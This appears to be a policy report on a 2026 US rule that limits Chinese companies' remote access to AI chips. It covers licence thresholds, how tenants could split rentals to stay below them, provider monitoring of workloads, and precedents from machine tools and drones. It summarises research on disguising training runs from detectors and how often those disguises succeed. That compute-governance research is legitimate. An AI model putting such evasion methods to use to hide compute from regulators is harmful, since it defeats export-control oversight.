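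Applying for a licence is also risky because the application admits in writing that the neocloud has been serving Chinese companies on a large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the government has made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave such companies remote access. A cautious operator that fears officials could later treat this service as illegal might cut its Chinese business below the threshold instead of applying.

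Under one large exemption, commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user, don't need a licence. This protects ordinary business at Chinese shopping and social media companies, but the same chips can also train a language model. A provider that relies on the exemption has to trust the customer's description of its work or find a way to check it.

### What 12 million TPP buys

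The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 TPP, added up across the chips that serve the customers in question. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. At the price Megaspeed paid for its H100 servers, they would cost about $23 million and draw a little under one megawatt, not counting cooling. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them are enough.

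The rescinded Diffusion Rule had a more generous allowance for small buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives it as 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. That limit counted chips shipped each year and excluded Chinese buyers, while the new one counts chips that Chinese customers can use at any time.

A cluster of 760 H100s is still useful to an AI developer. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or 57 days on its 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A cluster just under the threshold would need about 153 days, if training slowed only in proportion to the number of chips. So the rule would have delayed a model like V3 by roughly three months at most for a company that stayed under the threshold. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power, so their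 delay would be years.

Customers near the threshold bring in enough revenue to justify careful vetting by the provider. A customer renting 760 H100s at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would pay $13.3 million a year. A $100,000 investigation would cost less than 1 percent of that.

### Ten small rentals instead of one large one

Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a Chinese company wants 7,500 H100s. If it rents them all from one data centre, the provider needs a licence, but if it rents 750 from each of ten unconnected neoclouds, each provides 11.85 million TPP and none needs a licence.

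BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that an operator has networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. A provider therefore can't get below the threshold by splitting one connected cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether officials might count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation is a legitimate way to comply, and it also makes it easier to keep the Chinese customers' total below the threshold.

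The tenant can still spread its demand across unrelated providers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed this problem nine months before the rule came out. The memo draws on a working group on chip controls. Several members said that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. A tenth of the new rule's threshold would be 76 H100s, a level at which many universities and start-ups would have to explain themselves.

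Splitting a large training run across clusters in different cities slows it down, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Serving a finished model or running many small experiments is much easier to split. The rule is therefore better at obstructing large training runs than at limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent.

It's also hard to split a very large order among data centres. Megaspeed's records list orders for about 53,000 H100s and H200s. To rent that many without a licence, Chinese customers would need 70 unlinked data centres, and Malaysia had only 55 in operation in November 2026. A medium-sized developer could rent enough chips from a handful of data centres.

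A neocloud gains from this too. If it has 3,000 chips and a Chinese customer wants them all, it can rent out 750 without applying for anything and look for other customers for the rest. While chips are scarce, that costs it very little. If chips were plentiful, the other 2,250 might sit idle, and the neocloud would be more tempted to assume that a new customer with a Singapore address has no Chinese parent company.

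### Who gains from the exclusion

The second half of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more prone to diversion than most countries. The requirement excludes recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. Their suppliers need only report the shipments, which they must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

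| Cloud provider | To receive advanced chips in Malaysia | To rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| American | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence |
| Malaysian, Singaporean or Japanese | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese-owned | Licence, as before | Licence |

**Hyperscalers** gain the most. They face the same restriction on Chinese tenants as everyone else, but they can keep installing chips in their Malaysian data centers while local competitors wait for permission. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has a new hall with 20 megawatts for servers, enough for about 16,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, it loses about $23 million in rental income for each month it waits for chips. An American cloud provider next door avoids that loss and may pick up the customers.

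The 2024 draft imposed costs on American cloud companies and spared their foreign rivals, while the November rule does nearly the opposite. In that respect it resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft and, reportedly, Amazon supported. The American companies therefore have a commercial reason to favour the November rule, even if they dislike export controls in general. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027 and should make it clearer whether the companies will support the rule openly.

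**Asian neoclouds** lose twice, because they need permission both to buy chips and to rent them to a group of customers that has been important to them. They could try to qualify for the exclusion by selling themselves to an American company. Neoclouds with mostly Japanese or Malaysian customers may do better than others, because they will have an easier licence application and possibly fewer competitors once they get their chips.

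**Landlords**, who own the buildings but not the chips, can keep collecting rent by changing tenants. The exclusion depends on who receives the chips, not on who owns the site, so a Malaysian landlord can replace a neocloud with an American cloud company.

Resellers gain little from the extra work. They need a licence for each non-American customer in the five countries, and their margins leave little money for staff to prepare the applications. That helps explain why Rudometkin, the Illinois reseller, was so willing to accept Fleet Intelligence in exchange for approval.

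**Chinese tenants** lose their simplest route to large amounts of advanced computing, but they can stay under the threshold or rely on Huawei's chips. Tang and Tran also expect restrictions on renting to push some customers towards buying chips, which could mean more licensed H200 sales, if Beijing allows them, or more smuggling. Tighter rules for cloud companies could therefore create more work for the officials who look for diverted hardware.

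The effects on Nvidia are mixed. The exclusion favours the hyperscalers, and Nvidia has been supporting neoclouds partly to depend less on them. But as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it can sell the chips it can't ship to Johor to buyers elsewhere, such as in Texas.

### Malaysia's position

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries, or at least the most visible exposure. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment ($38.9 billion by the newspaper's conversion, possibly in Singapore dollars), which was 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*).

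 The United States was the country's largest foreign investor in that period, with about RM60 billion, against about RM38 billion from China.

These figures help explain why the government cooperated. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the American rules, while his ministry sought clarification on licensing and on services to third parties. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia went further after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, advising operators not to host the seven listed companies,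 lease them space or provide them with services.

The rule also puts direct pressure on governments, because BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip controls. This threat gives governments a reason to make their own data centres vet customers, which extends American influence to companies that American inspectors seldom visit.

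Investors reacted quickly, and shares in Malaysian companies connected with data centres fell on 17 November, with MN Holdings down as much as 19 percent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not pulled out. He expected projects that depend on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, to struggle to get funding.

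The rule can't be the only cause. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reported on 13 November, days before BIS published the rule, that bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres were on hold. The Megaspeed investigation and the expectation of new controls had evidently frightened lenders first. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

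An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project was gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never open. The former manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, half of it for Chinese clients. Some of the lost capacity may therefore have been speculation that would have failed anyway.

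China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Countries that host data centers would then face pressure from both the United States and China, their largest customers for computing power.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally writes its own regulations. But BIS stated in its press release for this rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had directed the work and written the text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

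BIS did not explain the remark. It may have wanted to give credit, or to distance itself from a policy it had not chosen. Suppliers have a practical problem because they must send their comments and licence applications to BIS, while the people who know what the drafters meant by a "linked" data centre may work elsewhere. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that, within days of the announcement, there was a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance.

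Uncertainty about who controls the policy also affects how much a supplier should spend on compliance. A neocloud will build a vetting department if it expects the threshold to stay in place, but it will do the minimum and wait if it expects BIS to rewrite the rule after the comment period or the White House to trade it away in talks with China.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule still does not cover computing power inside the United States. It applies when a company exports a chip or moves it abroad, so neither a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Virginia nor its provider appears to need a licence. The 2024 draft would at least have required the American provider to identify the customer.

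The Remote Access Security Act would let the government close this gap by extending its export-control powers to cloud services. The House had passed the bill by February 2026 (Tang and Tran), but the Senate does not appear to have done so since. Supporters on the House committee on China presented it as a clarification that "cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law", but BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions suggest that it would be a larger change.

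The working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought controls on data centres abroad were "quite doable", because officials can attach conditions to the export of the chips, as the November rule does. Members thought data centres in the United States were harder to control, because only the customer's instructions and the results cross a border. Congress could settle the question by giving BIS explicit authority, which would also make the overseas controls harder to challenge in court.

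Suppliers have different stakes in the bill. Nvidia has said it would support such a law, and the daily work of checking tenants would fall mostly on its customers. The bill could bring licences and identity checks to the hyperscalers' largest sites, which are in the United States, where the November rule does not apply to them, so an American cloud company could reasonably welcome the rule and lobby against the bill.

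## Whether cloud providers watch what customers run

A cloud provider that doubts a customer's claim to the November rule's exemption for recommender systems can learn a lot about the computing job without opening the customer's files. The largest providers promise not to open them, and that promise is part of what they sell.

### What a provider knows without reading anything

Cloud companies keep many records for their own purposes, such as billing, detecting fraud and finding faulty machines. *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues' proposal for spotting very large training runs, draws partly on interviews with providers to sort these records roughly as follows.

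| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes, but customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, and customers can hardly fake it |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No, by design |

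The billing records alone limit how large a model the customer can have trained. Heim and colleagues call this estimate **compute accounting**:

operations = chips × peak speed × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 of them for 90 days and gets a third of their peak speed:

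40,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 × 1/3 ≈ 10²⁶

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. A cloud provider can estimate a run's total by assuming the chips ran at a third of full speed, which is the only number in the calculation it doesn't know. Even if the chips ran at full speed, the total would be only three times as high.

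The total doesn't show what the customer did with the chips. They could have trained one large model or several small ones, or answered questions from the public with a finished model. Network traffic gives some clues. In a large training run, the machines constantly exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas a chatbot has to exchange data with its users over the internet.

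### How well software can recognise training

Sorting jobs by such clues is called **workload classification**. Heim and colleagues cited earlier research that reached 95 percent accuracy, but warned that a 5 percent error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did better in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine routine chip readings taken once a second, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They collected these from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, and their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the detector. It caught only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguises, which they designed using knowledge of how the detector worked, but at least 99.6 percent of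 disguised jobs that used several chips. That is encouraging because nobody trains a leading model on one chip. However, their largest test machines had only eight chips.

The provider controls the machine's underlying software, so it could falsify these readings, but a cloud tenant usually can't. A regulator that doesn't trust the provider would therefore need its own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish between training a model, running a finished one and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

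A power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one kind of disguise worked well against it, and in small experiments training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. The meter may be less accurate in real data centres than in the simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

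False alarms are probably a bigger problem for a provider than well-disguised training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that weren't training. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and ten of them are training. The detector would catch about ten and flag about 30 honest ones, so three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Rahman and Tajdari expect a provider to choose a less sensitive setting than a regulator would, to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

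Providers also have a commercial reason to classify jobs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that training left about 3 percent of the power supply to spare, because the chips all reach peak power at the same time, while running finished models left about 21 percent. A provider that can tell the two kinds of job apart can therefore connect more servers to the same supply.

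None of this would settle whether a tenant qualifies for the recommender exemption, because companies train recommender systems too.

### Computing that the provider can't read

Cloud companies routinely encrypt data while storing or sending it, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. **Confidential computing** protects the data during processing. The hardware isolates the job and encrypts its memory so that the provider's own staff and software can't read it. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer asks for an attestation of the hardware and software, and releases the decryption key only if they pass.

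Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer this protection, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article on the constitutional limits of such oversight. Amazon designed its version so that no employee can bypass it, even for maintenance.

This protection appeals to a hospital with patient records, or an AI developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It still works if a cloud employee is dishonest or a hacker breaks into the provider. It also helps the provider, which can't be blamed for leaking or handing over data it can't read.

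Confidential computing prevents the provider from checking code or training data, but the provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and can still measure how much power they use. It therefore does little to hide a very large training run, though it does hide what the model is learning. This matters if officials are worried about, for example, models trained on the genetic sequences of viruses.

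The same technology could let a customer prove one fact about its work. Suppose a regulator forbids training on those sequences without permission. The developer and the regulator could agree on a program that searches the training data for the sequences. The developer would run it inside the protected area, and the chip would sign a statement that this exact program had run and found nothing. The provider would learn the result without seeing the data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that auditors could also test a model this way without getting a copy of it.

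Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. A signed statement also covers only the job it describes, so a developer could run a forbidden job on other chips. The provider could help by checking that the declared jobs account for all the computing the customer rented.

American law may also push regulators toward collecting usage figures rather than customer data. Lu argues that the government could probably require providers to report objective figures such as processing power and training time. But forcing them to open encrypted customer data could amount to an unconstitutional search, and forcing them to write decryption tools could be compelled speech. Even if courts rejected these arguments, a provider that dislikes monitoring could use them to delay a rule for years.

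### Microsoft and the Israeli military's files

Microsoft had promised not to read files belonging to Israel's defence ministry, a customer. In May 2025, after employees objected to its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

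On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The newspaper had investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). At one megabyte a minute, that much storage would hold about 190 million hours of calls, though it is unclear how much of the data belonged to the unit.

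Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) stressed that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. The investigators had reviewed the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. These findings supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

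These files were on Microsoft's servers, and Smith said the company did not read them because of a promise to the customer. Critics have sometimes blamed the wrong obstacle, as in a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based advocacy group, which cites Microsoft's remark about customers' own servers as a sign that the company may miss other abuses.

Billing records would have shown the volume of data from the start, but little about whether it was phone calls or satellite pictures. Some employees probably knew more. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian as saying that Microsoft and the unit had worked together on a plan to move sensitive intelligence material into Azure. According to the centre's earlier report on the investigation, senior executives later worried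 that employees in Israel had concealed their knowledge from the first review. As at Cadence, the people who dealt with the customer probably had the most useful evidence.

### What the decision cost Microsoft

Microsoft has not published how much revenue it lost. It disabled only some services, and the ministry kept many agreements, including licences for Office and Windows. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported in May 2026 that the ministry wanted a smaller contract when the current one ended later that year. The ministry's computing units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which have dedicated contracts with the Israeli government.

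Microsoft's cut-off may have done little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. SecurityWeek reports that an Israeli security official told the Associated Press the decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. It adds that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from using its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions instead. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Microsoft's decision and complained that Amazon had not acknowledged the group's request.

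Acting did reduce some risks for Microsoft. Keeping the files in the Netherlands could have exposed it to legal trouble in Europe, and some of its own employees were protesting. It also faced a little pressure from investors. *Risky Business*, a briefing for shareholders, describes a proposal from 59 shareholders who together held just over $80 million of shares in a company worth trillions.

Managers also lost their jobs over the affair. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, left after the investigation and that Microsoft France took over the office.

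Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. It promised stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts, better oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Microsoft chose to vet its customers more carefully while keeping its privacy promise, since these measures all gather information from contracts and employees and don't involve reading customers' files.

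Not opening the files was probably also the profitable choice. Smith mentioned the "business value" of customers' trust in his message to employees. If Microsoft had opened one ministry's files after a newspaper report, other governments and banks on Azure would have had to consider when Microsoft might open theirs.

### Why a provider may prefer not to know

Providers look for abuse that hurts them directly. Someone who rents chips with a stolen card leaves the provider with an unpaid bill, and an attack launched from its servers can lead other networks to block its internet addresses. Providers have less financial reason to look for a surveillance archive or an undeclared training run, because the harm falls on people elsewhere and the customer keeps paying.

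Knowing about such harm can be expensive under a rule that, like the November rule, depends on what the supplier knew. In an invented example, a tenant who brings in $3 million of profit is breaking the rule, and the possible fine is $20 million. Without monitoring, officials have a 5 percent chance of discovering the tenant and showing that the provider had reason to know. If the provider receives an alert and ignores it, the chance rises to 25 percent.

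| Provider's choice | Profit kept ($m) | Expected fine ($m) | Result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Monitors and cuts the tenant off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitors and ignores the alert | 3 | 5 | −2 |

In the example, the provider earns the most by not monitoring. A promise not to fine providers that report their tenants wouldn't change this, because a provider that reports already faces no fine and still earns less. Monitoring becomes worthwhile only if the chance of a fine without it exceeds 15 percent, or if the law punishes failure to monitor.

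### Watching a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, and some of their largest cloud customers compete with them. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google while its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. A provider's records could reveal such a customer's plans. If a rival rents 40,000 chips for three months and their power draw follows a pattern typical of training, a new model is probably on the way, and the provider can estimate its size. Confidential computing would keep the model itself secret, but the provider could still infer the training schedule.

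A tenant in that position has good reason to oppose any extra monitoring by its provider, or to demand a contract that keeps the records away from the provider's AI staff. It could also move to a neocloud that has no models of its own to sell. Large providers risk losing some of their best customers if they offer to monitor more than rival clouds do. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting the readings itself, from its own power meters or from reports signed by the chips, so a cloud company wouldn't have to judge the work of a competing AI developer.

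## Machine tools and drones that limit where they work

Nvidia rejects any mechanism that would stop a chip from working in the wrong place, but Japanese machine-tool makers have sold machines with a similar mechanism for nearly twenty years. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of civilian drones, built no-fly zones into its products but has since replaced most of them with warnings. Some companies in both industries added these limits before any law required them, so their experience is fairly good evidence of what keeps such a feature in place.

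### What Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union

Machine tools cut metal into precise shapes, and the best can move along several axes at once to carve a curved surface such as a ship's propeller. A smoother propeller is quieter, which makes a submarine harder to find. During the Cold War, Japan and most Western allies agreed through a committee called COCOM not to sell machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc.

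Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight machine tools. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the first four, from 1981, as nine-axis machines two storeys high that weighed 220 tonnes each and cost $17.4 million together. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for civilian use. It disguised the other four, worth $10.7 million, as drilling machines.

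Toshiba Machine's parent company commissioned an inquiry, whose head said the sales had been authorised at the highest level of Toshiba Machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The inquiry's report also describes how whistleblowers were stifled and records burned, Time reports.

There are two accounts of how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of the small trading company that had introduced the Soviet buyers to Toshiba Machine contacted COCOM in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. The ministry's licence review did not catch the false description in either account.

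### The penalties

A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000, about 0.05 percent of the value of the sales, and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The government also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which did far more damage, costing it an estimated $100 million-plus in exports. Two executives at the parent company resigned.

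An export ban can deter a high-margin seller as much as a low-margin one, unlike a fine tied to the value of the sale, such as those American chip companies face. If Toshiba Machine earned the same margin on the lost exports as on the illegal ones, the ban cost it about 3.6 times what it had gained (100 / 28.1). Whatever that margin was, the illegal sales would then have been profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below about 28 percent.

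American politicians wanted harsher penalties, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to bar all Toshiba imports for at least two years, Tech Monitor reports. Congressional negotiators later agreed to ban imports from Toshiba Machine and federal purchases from its parent company, each for three years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Both bans were in the trade act that President Reagan signed in August 1988.

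Besides Toshiba Machine, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Few of those sales are remembered now, so a seller in the early 1980s could reasonably have thought its chance of punishment was low. The other firms' sales also make it hard to say how much of the submarines' improvement came from Toshiba's machines.

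### Machines that lock when someone moves them

Toshiba Machine lied about its product, but a maker can also sell an advanced machine honestly and then lose track of it when the buyer resells it or goes bankrupt. Japanese makers started fitting **relocation detectors**, which lock a machine if someone moves it, to deal with this second problem.

Yamazaki Mazak was an early adopter of such limits. Its machines won't run after a move until the company supplies a unique code, according to *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* by Vernyi, who edited a trade magazine. The head of Mazak's American business accepted that the company might lose some customers and that others might worry about resale value. Vernyi credits the decision to the personal convictions of Mazak's president and notes that it went beyond what the law required.

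Fear of punishment may have helped persuade toolmakers to fit detectors. Quality Magazine reports that in July 2007 the Japanese government banned Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring equipment, from exporting anything for six months, and restricted exports of its computer-controlled measuring machines for another two and a half years. Some toolmakers had already begun to fit detectors by March 2007, but the Mitutoyo case would have given the rest a reason to follow.

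DMG Mori, a large German-Japanese machine tool maker, says in *Export Control* that it fits a GPS-based device to every machine. To unlock a machine, export control staff register the position where the customer will install it and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading on site and confirms that it matches the registered position. If someone has moved the machine without permission, it stays locked.

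Taiwanese makers have a cheaper option. *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), a specification on the website of the Taiwanese machine-tool show TMTS, describes software that displays a QR code three to six months after delivery. The customer scans it with a phone, the maker's website checks the phone's location, and a technician enters the unlocking code. If nobody enters the code within seven days, the machine locks.

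The specification acknowledges that a smuggler could photograph the QR code and have someone scan it at the approved address, much as a decoy computer in Singapore could respond in place of chips in Shenzhen. The maker therefore has to send a trusted person to the machine. A hardware version adds a motion sensor with its own power supply, so it keeps recording while the machine is switched off and in transit.

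### What the Japanese government offered in return

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) at first only praised the detectors. Its 2007 notice urging stricter export control, *厳正な輸出管理の実施について*, calls them a sign of a positive attitude.

The buyer of a controlled machine normally promises to get the exporter's consent before moving it. A 2009 measure eased this requirement, and METI replaced that measure with a revised version the next year. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010) let buyers of machines with detectors leave moves within the same country out of the promise, as long as the owner and user stayed the same. The maker had to guarantee that the machine would lock if moved off its original floor, even within the same building. The maker also had to control the password and get the exporter's consent before releasing it.

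In March 2014 METI made detectors compulsory for **stock sales** of controlled machines to a large group of countries. In a stock sale, the maker ships a machine to a local dealer before there is a final buyer, so nobody can vet the user in advance. With this condition in place, METI allowed stock sales to China and India for the first time, but the condition also applied to countries where makers had been selling this way without detectors.

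A committee at CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, asked METI to drop the requirement for seven of those countries. They included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which are all also in the American chip rule of November 2026. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015) reports companies' complaints that a detector would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on cost. Since only certain people could enter the password, companies without a local service network would have to send staff from Japan to enter it. The committee argued that Japanese makers already carried a heavier burden after export than their Western rivals, and that METI should punish the dealers who broke their promises instead of burdening every dealer.

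The complaint about small lathes is plausible because a detector costs about the same for a cheap machine as for an expensive one. A hypothetical $4,000 for the device and one visit would add 10 percent to the price of a $40,000 lathe but only 0.8 percent to the price of a $500,000 machine. The maker pays first and recovers what it can from the customer, which is harder if a rival sells a similar lathe without a lock.

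Makers got a larger reward in 2025, 18 years after METI first praised the detectors. According to METI's summary of rule changes, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（規制の合理化・適正化）* (2025), the ministry extended a type of bulk licence to machine tools with detectors going to certain countries, so an exporter doesn't have to apply for each shipment. This is the kind of market access (M) that researchers want governments to offer chipmakers.

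### How customers and smugglers have responded

Some owners resent the locks. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a forum thread by someone who bought an expensive Mori Seiki (now DMG Mori) mill outright, then discovered that moving it at all would shut it down until the maker provided a code. Techdirt, which often criticises such restrictions, compares the lock to the copy protection on films and music.

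Honest owners can need that code at difficult times. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) advises users to consult their supplier before they scrap a machine, give it up in a bankruptcy or merger, or move it to escape a natural disaster. JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) also reproduces a plaque with the warning that strong vibration, as well as relocation, can trigger the lock.

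The best evidence on diversion comes from a request that the makers sent METI. In JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), they acknowledge that machine tools account for almost all breaches of buyers' promises about resale and relocation. They asked METI not to count a breach if the relocation detector had worked and the machine was unusable. The exporter would prove this with three photographs, showing the whole machine, the locked control panel and the serial number, and METI would not issue its usual corrective guidance.

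So some buyers move or resell machines without permission, and at least some of those machines lock as intended. Makers are likely to hear about these cases because the new user needs a code to unlock the machine. They are much less likely to hear about a user who defeats the lock, for instance by replacing the machine's controller, and neither the makers nor METI appears to publish an estimate of how often that happens. Replacing controllers would at least be slow, because a smuggler would have to do it one machine at a time. Rohlf wants an on-chip limit to slow smugglers in the same way.

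The request also shows that the exporter was still blamed even though the lock worked. If METI treats a locked machine like one that still runs, the maker pays for the detector and is still reprimanded, so its penalty term (P) barely falls.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI used geofencing to limit where its drones could fly. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). In 2015 DJI was preparing a mandatory update for the United States and Europe and adding temporary restrictions, such as around stadiums during sports events. A drone had recently crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament, and that January a DJI drone had crash-landed on the White House lawn.

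On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its American map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Its former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", according to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025), and drones no longer stop automatically at their edges. DJI had begun the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier.

DJI (2025) linked the American change to the aims of the FAA's Remote ID rule, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and position. Replying to a critical Hunterbrook article, *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, the company said that regulators give the operator "final responsibility" and that authorities now had the tools to enforce their rules.

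Geofencing was voluntary, as heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports, so DJI did not need the FAA's permission to remove it. American rules make the pilot responsible for staying out of closed airspace. The FAA instead used Remote ID to make pilots easier to identify and punish.

Critics replied that identifying a pilot afterwards doesn't prevent a collision. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, complained that users could ignore the new warnings, according to NTD's *Chinese Dronemaker DJI Drops Geofencing Function in US*. Hunterbrook added that hundreds of sensitive sites might now have to buy their own defences against drones, shifting the cost of prevention from DJI to people who had never bought its products. It also pointed out that a DJI drone had hit a firefighting plane over California days earlier. That collision is weak support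 for the critics' case, because the old limits were still in place.

For pilots who are lost or careless, a warning may work nearly as well as a hard limit, and a skilled saboteur could get around either. Replacing a hard limit with a warning matters most for pilots who know they are entering closed airspace but can't disable a geofence. After the Los Angeles fires, it seems plausible that there are quite a few such pilots.

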